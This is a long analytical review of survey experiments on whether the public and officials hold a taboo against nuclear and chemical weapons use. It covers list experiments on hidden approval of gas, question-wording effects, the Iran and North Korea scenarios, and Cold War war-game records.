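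The size of the imagined bomb could also affect responses. In Smetana and Vranka's terrorist scenario the nuclear weapon had a low yield, whereas Allison and colleagues specified no yield, and some respondents may have pictured the destruction of a city. The choice of terrorists as the target in Smetana and Vranka's scenario may also have raised approval, since vignettes about terrorists may artificially inflate support, according to *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* (2026). But neither point explains the North Korea result, where the target was an army and people disliked gas more than a nuclear strike, even though they expected the nuclear strike to kill more civilians.

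Events between the surveys may also have changed opinion. By January 2023 Russia had been making nuclear threats over Ukraine for months, and Allison and colleagues cite a December 2022 poll in which 69 percent of Americans reported anxiety about nuclear war. The effect of these events cannot be separated from the effects of retaliation and question format using the existing data, because all three changed together. An experiment could separate them by drawing respondents from the same pool and varying whether they judge one strike or many, and whether the enemy can retaliate.

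The two studies rank nuclear and chemical weapons differently, but in both, the gap between them is smaller than the gap between either one and conventional weapons. In the first study, support for nuclear and chemical strikes differed by seven points, and each had at least 22 points less support than conventional bombing. In the second, approval was 0.73 points lower for chemical weapons than for conventional ones, and another 0.18 points lower for nuclear weapons. Which of the two is less popular may depend on the details of the scenario.

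### Aversion to a category and the shallow taboo

The comparisons give reason to doubt Press and colleagues' claim that the public's aversion to nuclear weapons is weak. In the North Korea scenario, 43 percent would approve of the conventional campaign and 21 percent of the nuclear one. So at least 22 percent of the public, about half of those willing to bomb, would accept the conventional campaign but not the nuclear one. For gas, the same calculation gives at least 29 percent, or two-thirds of those willing to bomb. These people object to the weapon itself, since they would accept a conventional campaign that may kill tens of thousands of civilians.

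Many people who object to using these weapons might still accept their use if the stakes were high enough. Neither study raised the stakes far enough to find out how many would keep refusing if, say, 40,000 of their own soldiers were at risk. In the study by Allison and colleagues, even a modest increase in the chance of success slightly raised approval of nuclear strikes, and they conclude that Americans regard no weapon as forbidden in all circumstances. Yet more than two-thirds of the same respondents strongly supported bans on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons in the abstract. The restraint on governments could also be weaker or stronger than the public's, because Smetana, Vranka and Rosendorf found in *Elite-public gaps in support for nuclear and chemical strikes* that elites differ substantially from the public in their support for using nuclear and chemical weapons.

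The prudence behind T. V. Paul's tradition of non-use does not fully explain this aversion to gas either. Respondents who compared the two weapons more often expected nuclear use to set the worse precedent and anger allies more, yet people in the main experiment liked gas less. Part of the public's resistance seems to come from a dislike of the weapon itself, rather than from a calculation about consequences or an absolute refusal to use it. Smetana and colleagues suggest that violations of the chemical norm sometimes reinforce the stigma. If the dislike depends on who uses the weapon, gas attacks by widely despised governments may have this effect, whereas use by an admired country could weaken the stigma.

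## List experiments on hidden approval of chemical weapons

In the North Korea experiment, 14 percent of Americans and Britons said they would approve of a chemical strike. The true figure could be higher, because some people may approve of using chemical weapons but not want to admit it. If many people do this, the public's apparent opposition to chemical weapons partly reflects what people feel is acceptable to say.

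### Sincere and insincere norm-holders

Christopher Blair, Jonathan Chu and Joshua Schwartz study this possibility in *The Two Faces of Opposition to Chemical Weapons*. They distinguish sincere norm-holders, who have internalized the norm and object to chemical weapons both privately and publicly, from insincere norm-holders, who privately approve but say they object because they fear disapproval. An ordinary survey cannot tell the two groups apart because both give the same answer.

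Graeme Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020) argue in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias* that people hide an unpopular opinion from a survey only when four conditions hold. They must care how a particular person would react, think that this person could find out or guess their answer, believe they know which answer the person wants, and expect to suffer for giving a different one. That person might be an interviewer, a spouse in the same room, a government official, or the respondent, who may not want to think of themselves as someone who would gas people.

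Most Americans probably know which answer about chemical weapons is socially acceptable. But they have less reason to worry that anyone will find out their answer, at least in an online survey with no interviewer. Many of the weapons experiments ran online, so concealment may have distorted their results less than it would in a face-to-face poll.

### How a list experiment works

A list experiment lets people report a sensitive view without revealing it to anyone. Researchers randomly assign respondents to two groups. The control group sees several harmless statements, for example that the government should raise soldiers' pay or give old aircraft to museums. The treatment group sees the same statements plus a sensitive one, such as support for using chemical weapons in war. Respondents report how many statements they agree with, but not which ones.

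Since the groups are alike on average, they should agree with the same number of harmless statements. Each person in the treatment group who supports chemical weapons adds one to their count, and everyone else adds nothing. The difference between the two averages therefore estimates the share of people who hold the sensitive view:

estimated share = average count in the treatment group − average count in the control group.

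Suppose the control group averages 2.10 and the treatment group 2.35. The difference is 0.25, so an estimated 25 percent support using chemical weapons. If only 12 percent say so when the researcher asks directly, the other 13 points are hidden support.

This privacy comes at the cost of precision. With 1,000 people in each group and a standard deviation of 1 in the counts, the standard error of the difference is

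√(1²/1000 + 1²/1000) ≈ 0.045,

which gives a 95 percent margin of about 9 points either way. The true share could be anywhere from 16 to 34 percent, and the hidden part anywhere from about 4 to 22 points. If the researcher had put the direct question to all 2,000 people, its margin would have been only 1.4 points. List experiments are so imprecise because only half the sample sees the sensitive statement, and people's differing opinions on the harmless ones add noise. Graeme Blair and colleagues calculate that a typical list experiment would need 28,000 people to be as precise as a direct question put to 2,000.

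A survey after Kenya's 2007 election shows how the method works and how imprecise it can be. Respondents heard a list of campaign experiences, such as seeing posters near their home or meeting a politician, and said how many had happened to them. For one group, the list also included voting for a party or politician because they had given the respondent money. The counts that Graeme Blair and colleagues reprint average 1.73 without this item and 1.96 with it, which implies that about 23 percent had sold their vote. Clearly fewer admitted it when asked directly. Another group's list included simply receiving money from a party or politician, and the estimate was 20 percent. Anyone who voted for money must also have received it, so the difference must be due to chance or error.

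Researchers can reduce the noise with a double list experiment, in which each respondent answers two lists and the sensitive statement appears in one of them, chosen at random. This roughly halves the variance, as doubling the sample would.

### When the counts mislead

Imai (2012), in *List Experiments*, names three assumptions behind the estimate. The researcher must assign people to the groups at random. Adding the sensitive statement must not change how people answer the harmless ones. And people must be truthful about the sensitive statement when they give their count.

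The last assumption is most likely to fail for people who agree with every harmless statement. If they also support chemical weapons, their honest answer is the highest possible number, which reveals their view, so they may report one fewer. Researchers try to prevent this by including some statements that nearly everyone accepts and others that nearly everyone rejects.

Experts disagree about how often the assumptions hold. *Eliciting Information from Sensitive Survey Questions* (2020) concludes that most applications of the method violate them. Graeme Blair and colleagues found that 160 of 166 list experiments passed a standard test of whether adding the sensitive statement changes people's answers about the other statements. But that test covers only one of the assumptions, and an experiment can pass all the usual tests and still be wrong.

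Kuhn and Vivyan showed this in *The Misreporting Trade-Off Between List Experiments and Direct Questions in Practice* by studying voter turnout, which they could check against official records. They ran list experiments in New Zealand and London after the 2017 elections. Both experiments passed the standard tests and produced higher estimates of nonvoting than direct questions did. Researchers usually take a higher estimate as a sign that people hid the truth when asked directly.

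The records did not support that interpretation. The lists classified 7.5 percent of actual voters in New Zealand and 7.9 percent in London as nonvoters, although voters had no reason to hide that they had voted. With direct questions, the error was below 2 percent in both places. The lists also did not lead more nonvoters to admit that they hadn't voted. The most likely cause is carelessness, since counting statements takes more effort than answering yes or no. In London, the errors were concentrated among people who answered quickly and could not remember what was on the list.

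A longer list can by itself raise the number of statements respondents count. In *Placebo Statements in List Experiments*, Riambau and Ostwald found this inflation only among people with little education. They recommend making both lists equally long by giving the control group an extra statement that is certain to be false.

### The American results

Christopher Blair, Chu and Schwartz ran three list experiments on chemical weapons and found that 10 to 17 percent of Americans misstate their view of using these weapons when asked directly. In a summary that the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy (2022) republished, they estimated that about 10 percent of the public openly supports using them and about 15 percent hides its support, which makes about a quarter in total.

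This is a lot of concealment for a list experiment. Graeme Blair and colleagues combined 264 list experiments on other sensitive subjects. Where researchers had expected underreporting, it averaged 3.5 points, according to the paper's *Errata*. They found almost no sign that Americans and others hide prejudice about race, religion or sexual orientation. People overstated their support for authoritarian governments by about 14 points on average, but they may go to prison for admitting opposition, whereas an American who approves of gas risks only embarrassment.

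The comparison is a reason for caution, but it does not show that the chemical weapons estimate is wrong. Concealment varies widely between topics, and 15 points is well within the range that Graeme Blair and colleagues would expect from a new study. Chance is also a much less plausible explanation for three similar results than for one. However, an error that comes from the method, such as one caused by careless answering, could affect all three experiments in the same way.

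A rough calculation shows how much of the hidden support carelessness might explain. Let *π* be the true share who approve, λ the share of respondents who answer carelessly, and *d* the difference in average count between careless people in the two groups. If carelessness is unrelated to people's views, the list experiment will give

estimate = (1 − λ) × π + λ × d.

Careless people who pick a number at random average half a point more when the list is one statement longer, so *d* is 0.5. If they always pick the highest number, *d* is 1. The errors Kuhn and Vivyan report imply that about 14 percent of respondents were careless in the first case and about 7 percent in the second. Correcting the 25 percent estimate for this lowers true support to about 21 percent in the first case and 19 percent in the second. Since 10 percent approve openly, hidden support would fall from 15 percentage points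 to between 9 and 11.

Carelessness would have to be far more common to explain all 15 points. About 38 percent of respondents would have to answer at random, or 17 percent always pick the highest number. Some hidden approval therefore probably exists, but the true share may be closer to 10 percent than 15.

The estimate could also be too low. Some groups admire toughness, and people in them might exaggerate their willingness to use gas. *When Sensitivity Bias Varies Across Subgroups* (2024) examines the problems that arise when the embarrassing answer differs between groups. Exaggeration by some people would offset concealment by others, so the gap between the list estimate and the direct answers would understate how many people hide their approval.

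### Hidden approval and the other weapons experiments

Hidden approval cannot explain all of the public's aversion to gas. In the North Korea experiment, approval was 29 points lower for the chemical strike than for the conventional campaign. Even if 17 percent of respondents secretly approved of gas and nobody hid approval of conventional bombing, a 12-point gap would remain. But the gap between chemical and nuclear weapons was only seven points, and hidden approval could account for all of it if people are more embarrassed to approve of gas than of nuclear weapons. The list experiments asked about using chemical weapons in general rather than about a particular strike, so their results cannot simply be added to the earlier ones.

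Christopher Blair, Chu and Schwartz extend the same distinction to nuclear weapons and to elites. Americans seem to have less reason to hide approval of nuclear use, since more than half have openly approved of it in some scenarios. Direct surveys give an upper limit on the share of Americans with a nuclear taboo, and that limit would be lower if some respondents hid their approval.

Leaders' concealment can be easier to see because their actions contradict their words. Syria's president Bashar al-Assad called the use of chemical weapons "despicable" in an interview, although he had authorized their use against his own people. Leaders can gain from such statements. After the opposition politician Alexei Navalny was poisoned, the Russian government denied responsibility and Vladimir Putin publicly supported the norm. The republished summary links these denials to the fact that half of Russians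 doubt that anyone poisoned him.

### Incomplete internalization and social pressure

On one reading, the hidden approval shows that Americans have internalized the chemical norm less fully than they claim. If 10 percent approve openly and another 15 percent secretly, then about one in six of the people who do not openly approve repeat the norm without believing it. Christopher Blair, Chu and Schwartz worry that a shock like the attacks of September 11, 2001 could enlarge this group by making chemical weapons seem more useful, much as those attacks led the Bush administration to weaken the norm against torture.

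The other three-quarters of the public may sincerely oppose chemical weapons out of prudence rather than a taboo, and a list experiment cannot distinguish prudence from revulsion. It also cannot detect people who won't admit their approval even to themselves, because respondents still know which statements they counted. These people complicate the theory, since being ashamed to admit a view even in private is a sign of having absorbed part of the norm.

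The same figures also show that the norm has considerable social force. About three in five of the Americans who approve of chemical weapons hide their approval, which they would have no reason to do unless they expected others to condemn it. By contrast, when Germany began using lethal gas on a large scale in the First World War, it admitted doing so and argued that gas was more humane than other weapons. Christopher Blair, Chu and Schwartz take today's concealment as evidence that the norm is stronger than it was then.

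Willer, Kuwabara and Macy (2009), in *The False Enforcement of Unpopular Norms*, argue that people sometimes punish others for breaking a rule they themselves privately reject, to prove that their own compliance is genuine. They tested this in laboratory experiments on wine tasting and on judging an academic text. If people behave the same way about chemical weapons, someone who secretly approves of them might join in condemning a president who used them.

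The two readings are compatible. A president deciding whether to use chemical weapons would mostly see the opinions people are willing to express in public. Direct polls and protests would therefore show more opposition than exists in private, and the opposition they show could be enough to deter an attack.

But social pressure is a less reliable restraint than conviction. It has little influence in a voting booth, where people who hide their approval can safely support a candidate who favours using chemical weapons. It can also weaken once people discover how many others share their view. By some accounts, this happened in East Germany in 1989, when small protests in Leipzig revealed how widely people disliked the regime. By contrast, Americans who approve of using gas are only about a quarter of the public, even counting those who hide their approval. They might speak more freely if they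 learned this, but they would still be outnumbered unless some of the sincere opponents changed their minds.

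## Experiments that change the information, the reasons or the wording

Most of the high approval figures come from surveys in which respondents read a short mock news story. The researchers decided what respondents learned about the weapon, which options they could choose and whether the law came up. Other researchers have varied these details to see how much of the approval depends on them.

### Describing what a nuclear strike does

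Koch and Wells suspected that many Americans approve of nuclear strikes because they know little about what the weapons do to people. In a 2018 YouGov survey, they described an enemy country trying to develop nuclear weapons that might someday threaten the United States. Respondents chose between a nuclear and a conventional strike on the weapons facility, then said whether they would approve if the president ordered the nuclear one. A control group read nothing about the aftermath. Other groups read about the damage to a city's buildings and surroundings, or about what would happen to its civilians.

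| | No details of the aftermath | Harm to civilians described |
|---|---|---|
| Would choose the nuclear strike | 22% | 14% |
| Would approve if the president ordered it | 67% | 35% |

Describing the harm to civilians lowered approval of a nuclear strike by 32 points but preference for one by only eight. At least 45 percent of the control group would have approved of a strike that they would not have chosen themselves, compared with at least 21 percent of those who read about the victims. Much of the control group's approval therefore seems to have been a willingness to back the president, and reading about the consequences weakened it.

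Ignorance probably explains part of the change. One respondent chose the nuclear strike so that people would not "linger" as they might after a missile attack, although many survivors of a nuclear explosion suffer terrible burns and radiation sickness. General Leslie Groves, who had directed the American atomic bomb project, encouraged the same mistake in November 1945, when he told a Senate committee that radiation was a pleasant way to die. But a graphic description may also upset people or hint at the answer the researchers hope for, and the experiment cannot separate these effects from the effect of learning.

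According to Peace Science Digest's *Awareness of the Specific Harm Caused by Nuclear Weapons Reduces Americans’ Support* (2022), people who read about the victims felt more sympathy for them and were less likely to blame them for their government's actions. They may also have been thinking about what such a strike would do to their own country. In a second experiment, stating a risk of nuclear retaliation also lowered support. Koch and Wells conclude that Americans have a tradition of non-use rather than a taboo. More than a third of respondents still approved after reading about the victims, which is consistent with that conclusion.

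### Reminders of law and ethics

Carpenter and Montgomery (2020), in *The Stopping Power of Norms*, kept Sagan and Valentino's story about a war with Iran but changed the questions around it. Their 2,500 American respondents read a version in which bombing the city would kill 100,000 civilians. Carpenter and Montgomery describe the attack as saturation bombing, so their results are more relevant to noncombatant immunity than to the nuclear taboo. They report the main figures in *Americans to Trump*, published by OpenGlobalRights.

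| Question or group | Chose the strike |
|---|---|
| Original question, with two options | 57% |
| Same question, after one about whether attacking civilians is wrong | 46% |
| People who knew that attacking civilians is illegal | 45% |
| People who did not know | 72% |
| Open question about what they would do as president | 34% |

Support was lower than in the original study even with the original wording. Sagan and Valentino report in *Does the Noncombatant Immunity Norm Have Stopping Power* (2020) that in 2015, 67 percent preferred the conventional bombing and 56 percent the nuclear strike. A different sample or year can therefore change the result about as much as the question on ethics did (11 points).

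When asked about ethics, about 80 percent of respondents agreed that it is wrong to attack civilians deliberately, yet 46 percent then chose to do it. At least 26 percent of the sample must therefore have given both answers. That is more than half of the people who chose the strike, and ignorance of the principle cannot explain their choice.

Knowledge of the law was associated with a bigger difference, 27 points, but Carpenter and Montgomery could not assign that knowledge at random, and people who favour the strike may conclude that it must be legal. *Breaking Bad* (Carpenter, Montgomery and Nylen 2020) found that the scenario itself can change people's beliefs about the law. According to UMass Amherst, people who had already considered bombing the Iranian city were much more likely to call the bombing of civilians legal than people who answered the legal question first.

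Carpenter and colleagues conclude that these surveys can prime people to approve of war crimes. Offering the destruction of a city as one of two options, without mentioning the law, makes it look like a legitimate choice. *Breaking Bad* also reports that telling people about earlier findings can increase support, so headlines about Americans' willingness to bomb Iran might make people more willing. *Americans are shockingly willing to kill civilians?* (2019) raises a similar objection to the North Korea survey, in which the preventive strike would have violated the UN Charter.

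Support for the strike was lowest, at 34 percent, when people answered in their own words. Nearly half of this group rejected both the strike and the ground war, and suggested withdrawing, negotiating, bombing only military targets or never starting the war. No more than about a fifth can have chosen the ground war, so the strike was still more popular among those who chose between the two. Support fell mainly because people rejected both options.

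The open-ended question better shows what Americans would want a president to do, because a real president usually has more than two options. But it is a weaker test of a taboo, which should hold even when every alternative is bad. People who propose negotiations have not said what they would do if negotiations failed. In Sagan and Sinclair's Hiroshima survey, many people who hoped to avoid the choice accepted attacks on cities once their preferred alternative had failed.

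In their reply, Sagan and Valentino call the public's support for an illegal and unethical strike "deeply troubling" and recall that they had proposed research on how to reduce it. Their original conclusion applied to Americans who had been provoked and wanted to save their own soldiers, so it could be true even if, as Carpenter and Montgomery expect, a majority would oppose the bombing after a public debate in which people invoke the law.

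That prediction depends on how well reminders of law and ethics work when somebody argues the other side. *Atomic Arguments and Counter-Arguments* (Sagan and Valentino, 2025) studies how people respond to conflicting messages about nuclear use. In a real crisis, supporters of the strike would answer moral objections with their own arguments, so a single reminder of ethics might lower support by less than 11 points. A sustained campaign by generals and humanitarian organisations might have a larger effect.

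### Separating the weapon from the story

An experiment that uses a single scenario cannot show whether the weapon would have the same effect in another. *Public Opinion and Nuclear Use*, by Bowen, Goldfien and Graham, uses factorial experiments. Like the conjoint experiment by Allison and colleagues, these vary several features of a scenario at once, so researchers can check whether the weapon's effect depends on the scenario.

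The weapon's effect on support seems to depend on the scenario. Support was 11 points lower for a nuclear strike than for a conventional one in Sagan and Valentino's scenario of a war with Iran, about ten points lower in Schwartz's scenario of an American strike on a laboratory, and 22 points lower in the North Korea scenario by Smetana and colleagues. But the studies also differed in their samples, questions and years, so it is unclear how much of the variation comes from the scenarios.

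In a factorial experiment, one pool of respondents would be divided at random between the scenarios. Let C be the share who support the conventional strike and N the share who support the nuclear one. The difference in the weapon's effect between scenarios 1 and 2 is

(C₁ − N₁) − (C₂ − N₂).

Estimating this difference requires a large sample. With 2,000 respondents split equally among the four versions, the 95 percent margin of error is about 4 points for the weapon's average effect and about 9 points for the difference between scenarios. Even the gap between 11 and 22 points would be only just distinguishable from chance.

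Varying several features also shows how people weigh one concern against another. According to Peace Research Center Prague, respondents in the conjoint experiment favoured strikes that killed fewer people even when these were less likely to succeed. The 2017 experiment could not have shown this because respondents were never given that choice.

### Approval as a moral judgement

Support rose when strikes were more effective, which Press and colleagues took as a sign that people judge nuclear weapons by their usefulness. Rathbun and Stein object in *Greater Goods* that researchers who reason this way misunderstand morality in two ways. They equate concern for consequences with national selfishness, although a person who wants the fewest deaths on all sides is also weighing consequences. They also equate moral obligation with a ban on certain weapons, although people can feel morally obliged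 to use force.

Loyalty is one source of such an obligation. Someone may believe that a country owes its soldiers protection and would betray them by letting 20,000 die to spare an enemy city. Their support for attacking the city would rise with the number of soldiers at risk, as would the support of someone who only compares consequences. An experiment that varies only the number of soldiers cannot distinguish these two motives.

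People who want retribution can support a strike even when it offers no military advantage. This motive may explain why some of the people in the Al Qaeda experiment preferred the nuclear strike when a conventional one was equally likely to work. The Iran story also includes a wrong to avenge, so respondents who support the bombing may be thinking about what Iran deserves as well as how to end the war.

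*Just business*, a study of American and Russian opinion, found that people readily turn strategic facts into moral judgements. Americans read about a fictional country developing nuclear weapons. Its military capability, history and conflicts of interest with the United States made them see it as more threatening, largely because they also judged it more immoral. Similarly, a re-analysis of Rathbun and Stein's data found that people with "binding" values such as loyalty condemned terrorists more strongly, and that this condemnation accounted for much of their greater support for using nuclear weapons against the terrorists. But condemnation was not randomly assigned, so some people may have condemned the terrorists more strongly to justify a strike they already favoured.

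Slovic, Mertz and colleagues (2020), in *Virtuous violence from the war room to death row*, reran the Iran scenario in August 2019 with 444 Americans, about half of them Democrats and half Republicans. The news story was the same as in the original study, but 34.2 percent approved of the nuclear strike, compared with about 60 percent originally. As in the original study, approval was almost the same whether the strike would kill 100,000 or 2 million civilians. But with about 220 people per version, true approval could have been up to nine percentage points lower for the deadlier strike than for the other.

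The paper's title refers to the theory of anthropologist Alan Fiske and psychologist Tage Rai that people often commit violence because they think it is morally right. In line with this, approval was much higher among people who thought the strike ethical or held Iran's leaders responsible for the deaths. It was also more than three times as high among people who put gun rights ahead of gun control as among those who put gun control first. In a second survey, about conventional missiles, people who supported killing out of proportion to the provocation also tended to support punitive domestic policies. Punitiveness therefore seems related to support for violence in general rather than for nuclear weapons in particular.

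Slovic and colleagues also asked respondents to choose one of five pairs of circles to show how close they felt to Iranians. Among those who chose circles that did not overlap, 47 percent approved of the strike, compared with 7 and 12 percent among those who chose the two pairs that overlapped most. Feeling close to the victims may make people less willing to bomb them, but people who already want a strike may also distance themselves from its victims.

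Punitiveness is as hard to separate from party here as in the 2024 survey reported in *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, where 67.6 percent of Republicans and 7.7 percent of Democrats scored high on it. But some of that survey's eight questions on punitiveness did not mention a partisan issue. Two of these were whether "some people deserve to suffer" and whether the respondent believed in Hell. Each of the eight questions predicted support for nuclear use on its own, which suggests that the link between punitiveness and that support does not come only from answers about guns or abortion.

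Moral approval of nuclear use conflicts with a taboo at least as much as calculated approval does, because either way the person accepts nuclear use. The difference matters more for changing people's minds. Being told that a strike would not work might persuade someone who is calculating, but not someone who wants Iran punished. Describing the victims may work better on someone who wants punishment, since in Koch and Wells's experiment it made people less likely to blame civilians for their government's actions.

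### Abstract questions and scenarios

People reject nuclear weapons far more often when the question doesn't describe a scenario. In January 2025, Battistelli and Farruggia (2025), in *Public Opinion Between Rearmament and Crisis of the Nuclear Taboo*, asked 802 Italians to choose between two statements. Eighty-one percent agreed that nuclear weapons are fundamentally different from conventional ones and that using them is always wrong. Only 10 percent agreed that nuclear weapons are merely more powerful and may sometimes be appropriate.

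The share of people who reject nuclear use without exception may be lower than 81 percent, because each statement combines two claims. No statement matched the view that nuclear weapons are fundamentally different from other weapons but that using them might be justified in an emergency. Battistelli and Farruggia asked the people who had said "always wrong" for their reasons.

| Reason for rejecting nuclear use | Share of those who called it always wrong |
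|---|---|
| Serious and lasting harm to civilians | 51% |
| Possible retaliation | 15% |
| Immoral in itself | 12% |
| A dangerous precedent | 8% |
| Harm to the environment | 8% |
| Illegal | 6% |

Of the respondents who called nuclear use "always wrong", only 18 percent (about 15 percent of the whole sample) gave a reason that does not depend on its consequences, namely that it is immoral or illegal. Some people may think nuclear use immoral because of what it does to civilians, and the survey would count them as concerned with consequences, so this figure probably understates how many people hold a taboo. But the 23 percent who cited retaliation or precedent gave the prudential reasons behind a tradition of non-use, even though they too had called nuclear use always wrong.

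Battistelli and Farruggia argue that a standard, abstract poll records an opinion, which is detached and reasoned, while a scenario records an attitude, which is more immediate and emotional. The two can differ without either being false. They also criticise the mock news stories for including influential details such as the views of military leaders. In the four-country experiment, for example, American participants read a headline in which the Joint Chiefs said a nuclear strike would double the chances of destroying a terrorist laboratory.

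In reply to critics, Sagan and Valentino call their scenarios "realistic tests", because a taboo matters most when a country faces a plausible enemy. With Dill, they add that respondents may be less emotionally invested than people in a real war. Approval could therefore be higher in a real war than in a survey, but this is hard to confirm. Emotion can raise or lower approval. Writing about death made Horschig's Israeli respondents more approving, while reading about the victims made Koch and Wells's American respondents less approving.

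Asking the same people both kinds of question tests the distinction better. Gelpi and Assaf did this in *The Trump Taboo Test*, which surveyed 1,567 Americans in the week before the 2016 presidential election. Of these, 27 percent thought the United States should, in principle, be willing to use nuclear weapons first. The share rose only to 31 percent when the question was about using tactical nuclear weapons against the Islamic State.

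Respondents to that second question read that supporters wanted to end the conflict quickly and save lives, and that opponents thought first use immoral and likely to encourage other countries to build nuclear weapons. The question named a hated enemy but did not describe a failed invasion or thousands of soldiers about to die. The small increase suggests that naming a hated enemy is not enough to produce the high approval found in other scenarios. The severe consequences of refusing to strike and the absence of arguments against a strike probably matter more.

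### What happens when a real politician proposes it

Gelpi and Assaf mainly wanted to know whether politicians can persuade their supporters to abandon the norm. During his campaign, Donald Trump had said that he would consider using nuclear weapons against the Islamic State and had supported their spread to allies such as Japan. Respondents read a news article with his real statements on one of these subjects or on the nuclear deal with Iran, which most Republican politicians opposed. Half of the articles attributed the same words to Paul Evans, an invented Republican candidate for the Senate. Attributing the statements to Trump rather than Evans made no significant difference.

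The table compares the answers of Republicans who had read about the subject in question with those of Republicans who had read about something else. The comparison figure for the Iran deal is a range because there were two other articles.

| Republicans' view | After another article | After the article on this subject |
|---|---|---|
| The Iran deal makes the world less safe | 57–63% | 78% |
| The United States should be willing to use nuclear weapons first | 40% | 32% |
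| It should use them against the Islamic State | 44% | 43% |

Republicans followed their politicians on the Iran deal but not on nuclear use, which Gelpi and Assaf take as a sign that supporters of the norm have internalized it. The war scenarios test a different kind of strength, since a voter may ignore a candidate's call for a nuclear strike and still support one to save 20,000 soldiers. The experiment also had only around 170 Republicans per article, so it could have missed an increase in support of several points. And respondents may already have heard Trump's statements during the campaign, in which case one more article would have had little effect.

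The norm against spreading nuclear weapons was easier to weaken. The article on that subject lowered the share of Republicans who called preventing their spread "very important" from 77 to 57 percent, though it did not make Republicans more likely to oppose the goal of eliminating nuclear weapons. A politician may find it easier to persuade supporters that a norm is unimportant than that it is wrong.

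Other norms of war may be more vulnerable to a leader's influence. *Killing Machines* (2025) reports experiments from 2020, when Trump was president. Conservatives showed less regard for the law of war than other Americans, and real video clips of Trump could widen the difference. Video may be more persuasive than a news article, and a president more persuasive than a candidate. The clips also concerned the law of war in general, so the experiments do not show that Trump could have changed opinion on nuclear use.

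### Which findings survive

Surveys do not consistently find majority support for nuclear use. Approval of the same hypothetical strike on Iran was about 60 percent in 2015 and 34 percent in 2019, and approval of a president's strike in Koch and Wells's survey fell by almost half when respondents read about the victims. The share of Americans who approve depends so much on the sample and the design that no single figure describes the public in general. The evidence also does not support the conclusion that people are indifferent to civilian deaths and ethics, since they respond to both when a survey draws attention to them.

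The most robust finding is that a substantial minority will accept nuclear use. About a third approved in three cases: after reading about the victims, in the 2019 rerun of the Iran scenario, and when Gelpi and Assaf mentioned the moral objection in the question. These studies asked different things, so the similar figures may be a coincidence, but none found the near-unanimous refusal that a widely shared taboo would produce. Even the Italian survey, which came closest, found many people rejecting nuclear use out of prudence.

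Most comparisons also find less support for nuclear strikes than for conventional ones, though the size of the gap varies. Studies have linked punitiveness with acceptance of nuclear use in several American samples and in Italy, where people who supported the death penalty and armed self-defence were more likely to accept it. Being on the political right no longer predicted acceptance once Battistelli and Farruggia controlled for these views.

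## Evidence from officials, soldiers and publics at war

Nearly all the respondents discussed so far were civilians reading about a hypothetical war. In a real crisis, presidents, ministers and senior officers would decide whether to use these weapons, with better information and with responsibility for the consequences. Some researchers have therefore studied officials directly. A survey of American soldiers from 1944 and polls from the current war with Iran add evidence from people whose country was at war.

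### Officials and citizens compared

Logan (2025), in *Elite–Public Gaps on Nuclear Weapons*, ran parallel survey experiments with the American public before and after the war in Ukraine began, and with a group of American military officers and strategists. The public was willing to support nuclear use, but the officers and strategists were significantly more reluctant.

Studies in Europe also find that politicians and voters differ. In *Elite-public gaps in support for nuclear and chemical strikes*, Smetana and colleagues compared British parliamentarians with British citizens and found "substantial" gaps for both kinds of weapon. Smetana and Onderco (2022), in *Elite-Public Gaps in Attitudes to Nuclear Weapons*, found gaps between German parliamentarians and citizens on nuclear use, disarmament and the American nuclear weapons kept in Europe. A survey in which half the public approves of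 a strike therefore doesn't reliably predict what a government would do.

Logan attributes the American gap to most people rarely thinking about nuclear weapons and knowing little about them. Members of the public who knew more, or who cared more about the issue, answered more like the officers and strategists. This fits Koch and Wells's finding that approval fell when respondents read about the victims. It also suggests that public support for nuclear use would drop in a real crisis, when the issue would dominate the news for days. But people who know a lot about nuclear weapons differ from others in many ways, so their knowledge may not cause their reluctance.

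An officer's reluctance to use nuclear weapons may reflect prudence rather than a taboo. People who have studied nuclear war know what the weapons do to people, which could revolt them. They also know how an adversary might retaliate and how hard it would be to stop the exchange, which could make them cautious.

Officials who support nuclear use less than the public does may still reason in the same way. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* warns that the biases it found among ordinary Americans, such as giving each additional death less weight as the total grows, may also affect military and civilian leaders. Officials could start from lower support and still become more willing to use nuclear weapons as expected losses rose.

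### Officials in Cold War war games

Pauly (2018), in *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?*, used records of Cold War political-military war games to study how American officials argued about nuclear use. Teams of senior officials and officers played out an imaginary crisis, then discussed why they had acted as they did while staff recorded the discussion. Because the games' crises were invented, the government has been readier to declassify these records than those of real crises.

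Pauly studied 26 war games held between 1958 and 1972, some against nuclear-armed opponents and some against non-nuclear ones. The players included McGeorge Bundy, who also dealt with real nuclear crises as national security adviser. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, the Pentagon official John McNaughton, who had played in games designed by the strategist Thomas Schelling, said the crisis "sure demonstrates how realistic Schelling's games are".

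Players were reluctant to use nuclear weapons, and Pauly recorded the reasons they gave. The counts below come from Ludvik (2019), in *Article Review 120*. One game can be counted under several reasons.

| Reason for holding back | Games in which players gave it, out of 26 |
|---|---|
| Fear of retaliation or escalation | 12 |
| No military need for nuclear weapons | 9 |
| Damage to the country's reputation | 8 |
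| Ethics | 2 or 3 |
| A dangerous precedent | 1 |

Ludvik concludes that few policymakers can have shared a taboo, since people who did would have mentioned it. The listed concerns also differ from the public's. Press and colleagues found that members of the public who opposed nuclear use worried mainly about setting a precedent, a concern that came up in only one game.

The counts are less exact than they look. Ludvik thinks about a quarter of Pauly's coding decisions are debatable. In one 1972 game, the players saw no "real role for nuclear weapons" in a limited conflict and also feared escalation, but Pauly coded only the fear. The available descriptions of the scenarios are also very short, and in one the only detail is that there was a crisis in Poland. NATO did not use nuclear weapons when the Soviet Union crushed Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968, and its restraint can be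 explained without a taboo. If a game's crisis was similar, the players' restraint is little evidence of a taboo.

The game DETEX is more informative because its designers tried to make small tactical nuclear weapons as attractive and as free of risk as possible. The players still could not see how nuclear bombing would deter further attacks. In the survey experiments, respondents read how likely the strike was to work or how many soldiers it would save. Officials who have to judge this for themselves may doubt that a strike would achieve anything, and that doubt can restrain them even if they have no moral objection.

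Silence about ethics is also only weak evidence that ethics played no part. Professional strategists may prefer to argue in terms of practical drawbacks and risks, and people who find an option unthinkable may never bring it up. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021) studies war games played in the 1950s at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the American military. Many people at RAND had fled or lived through the Second World War, and few of them theorised lightly about nuclear war. Still, a claim that officials held a taboo needs positive evidence, and Pauly's records contain very little.

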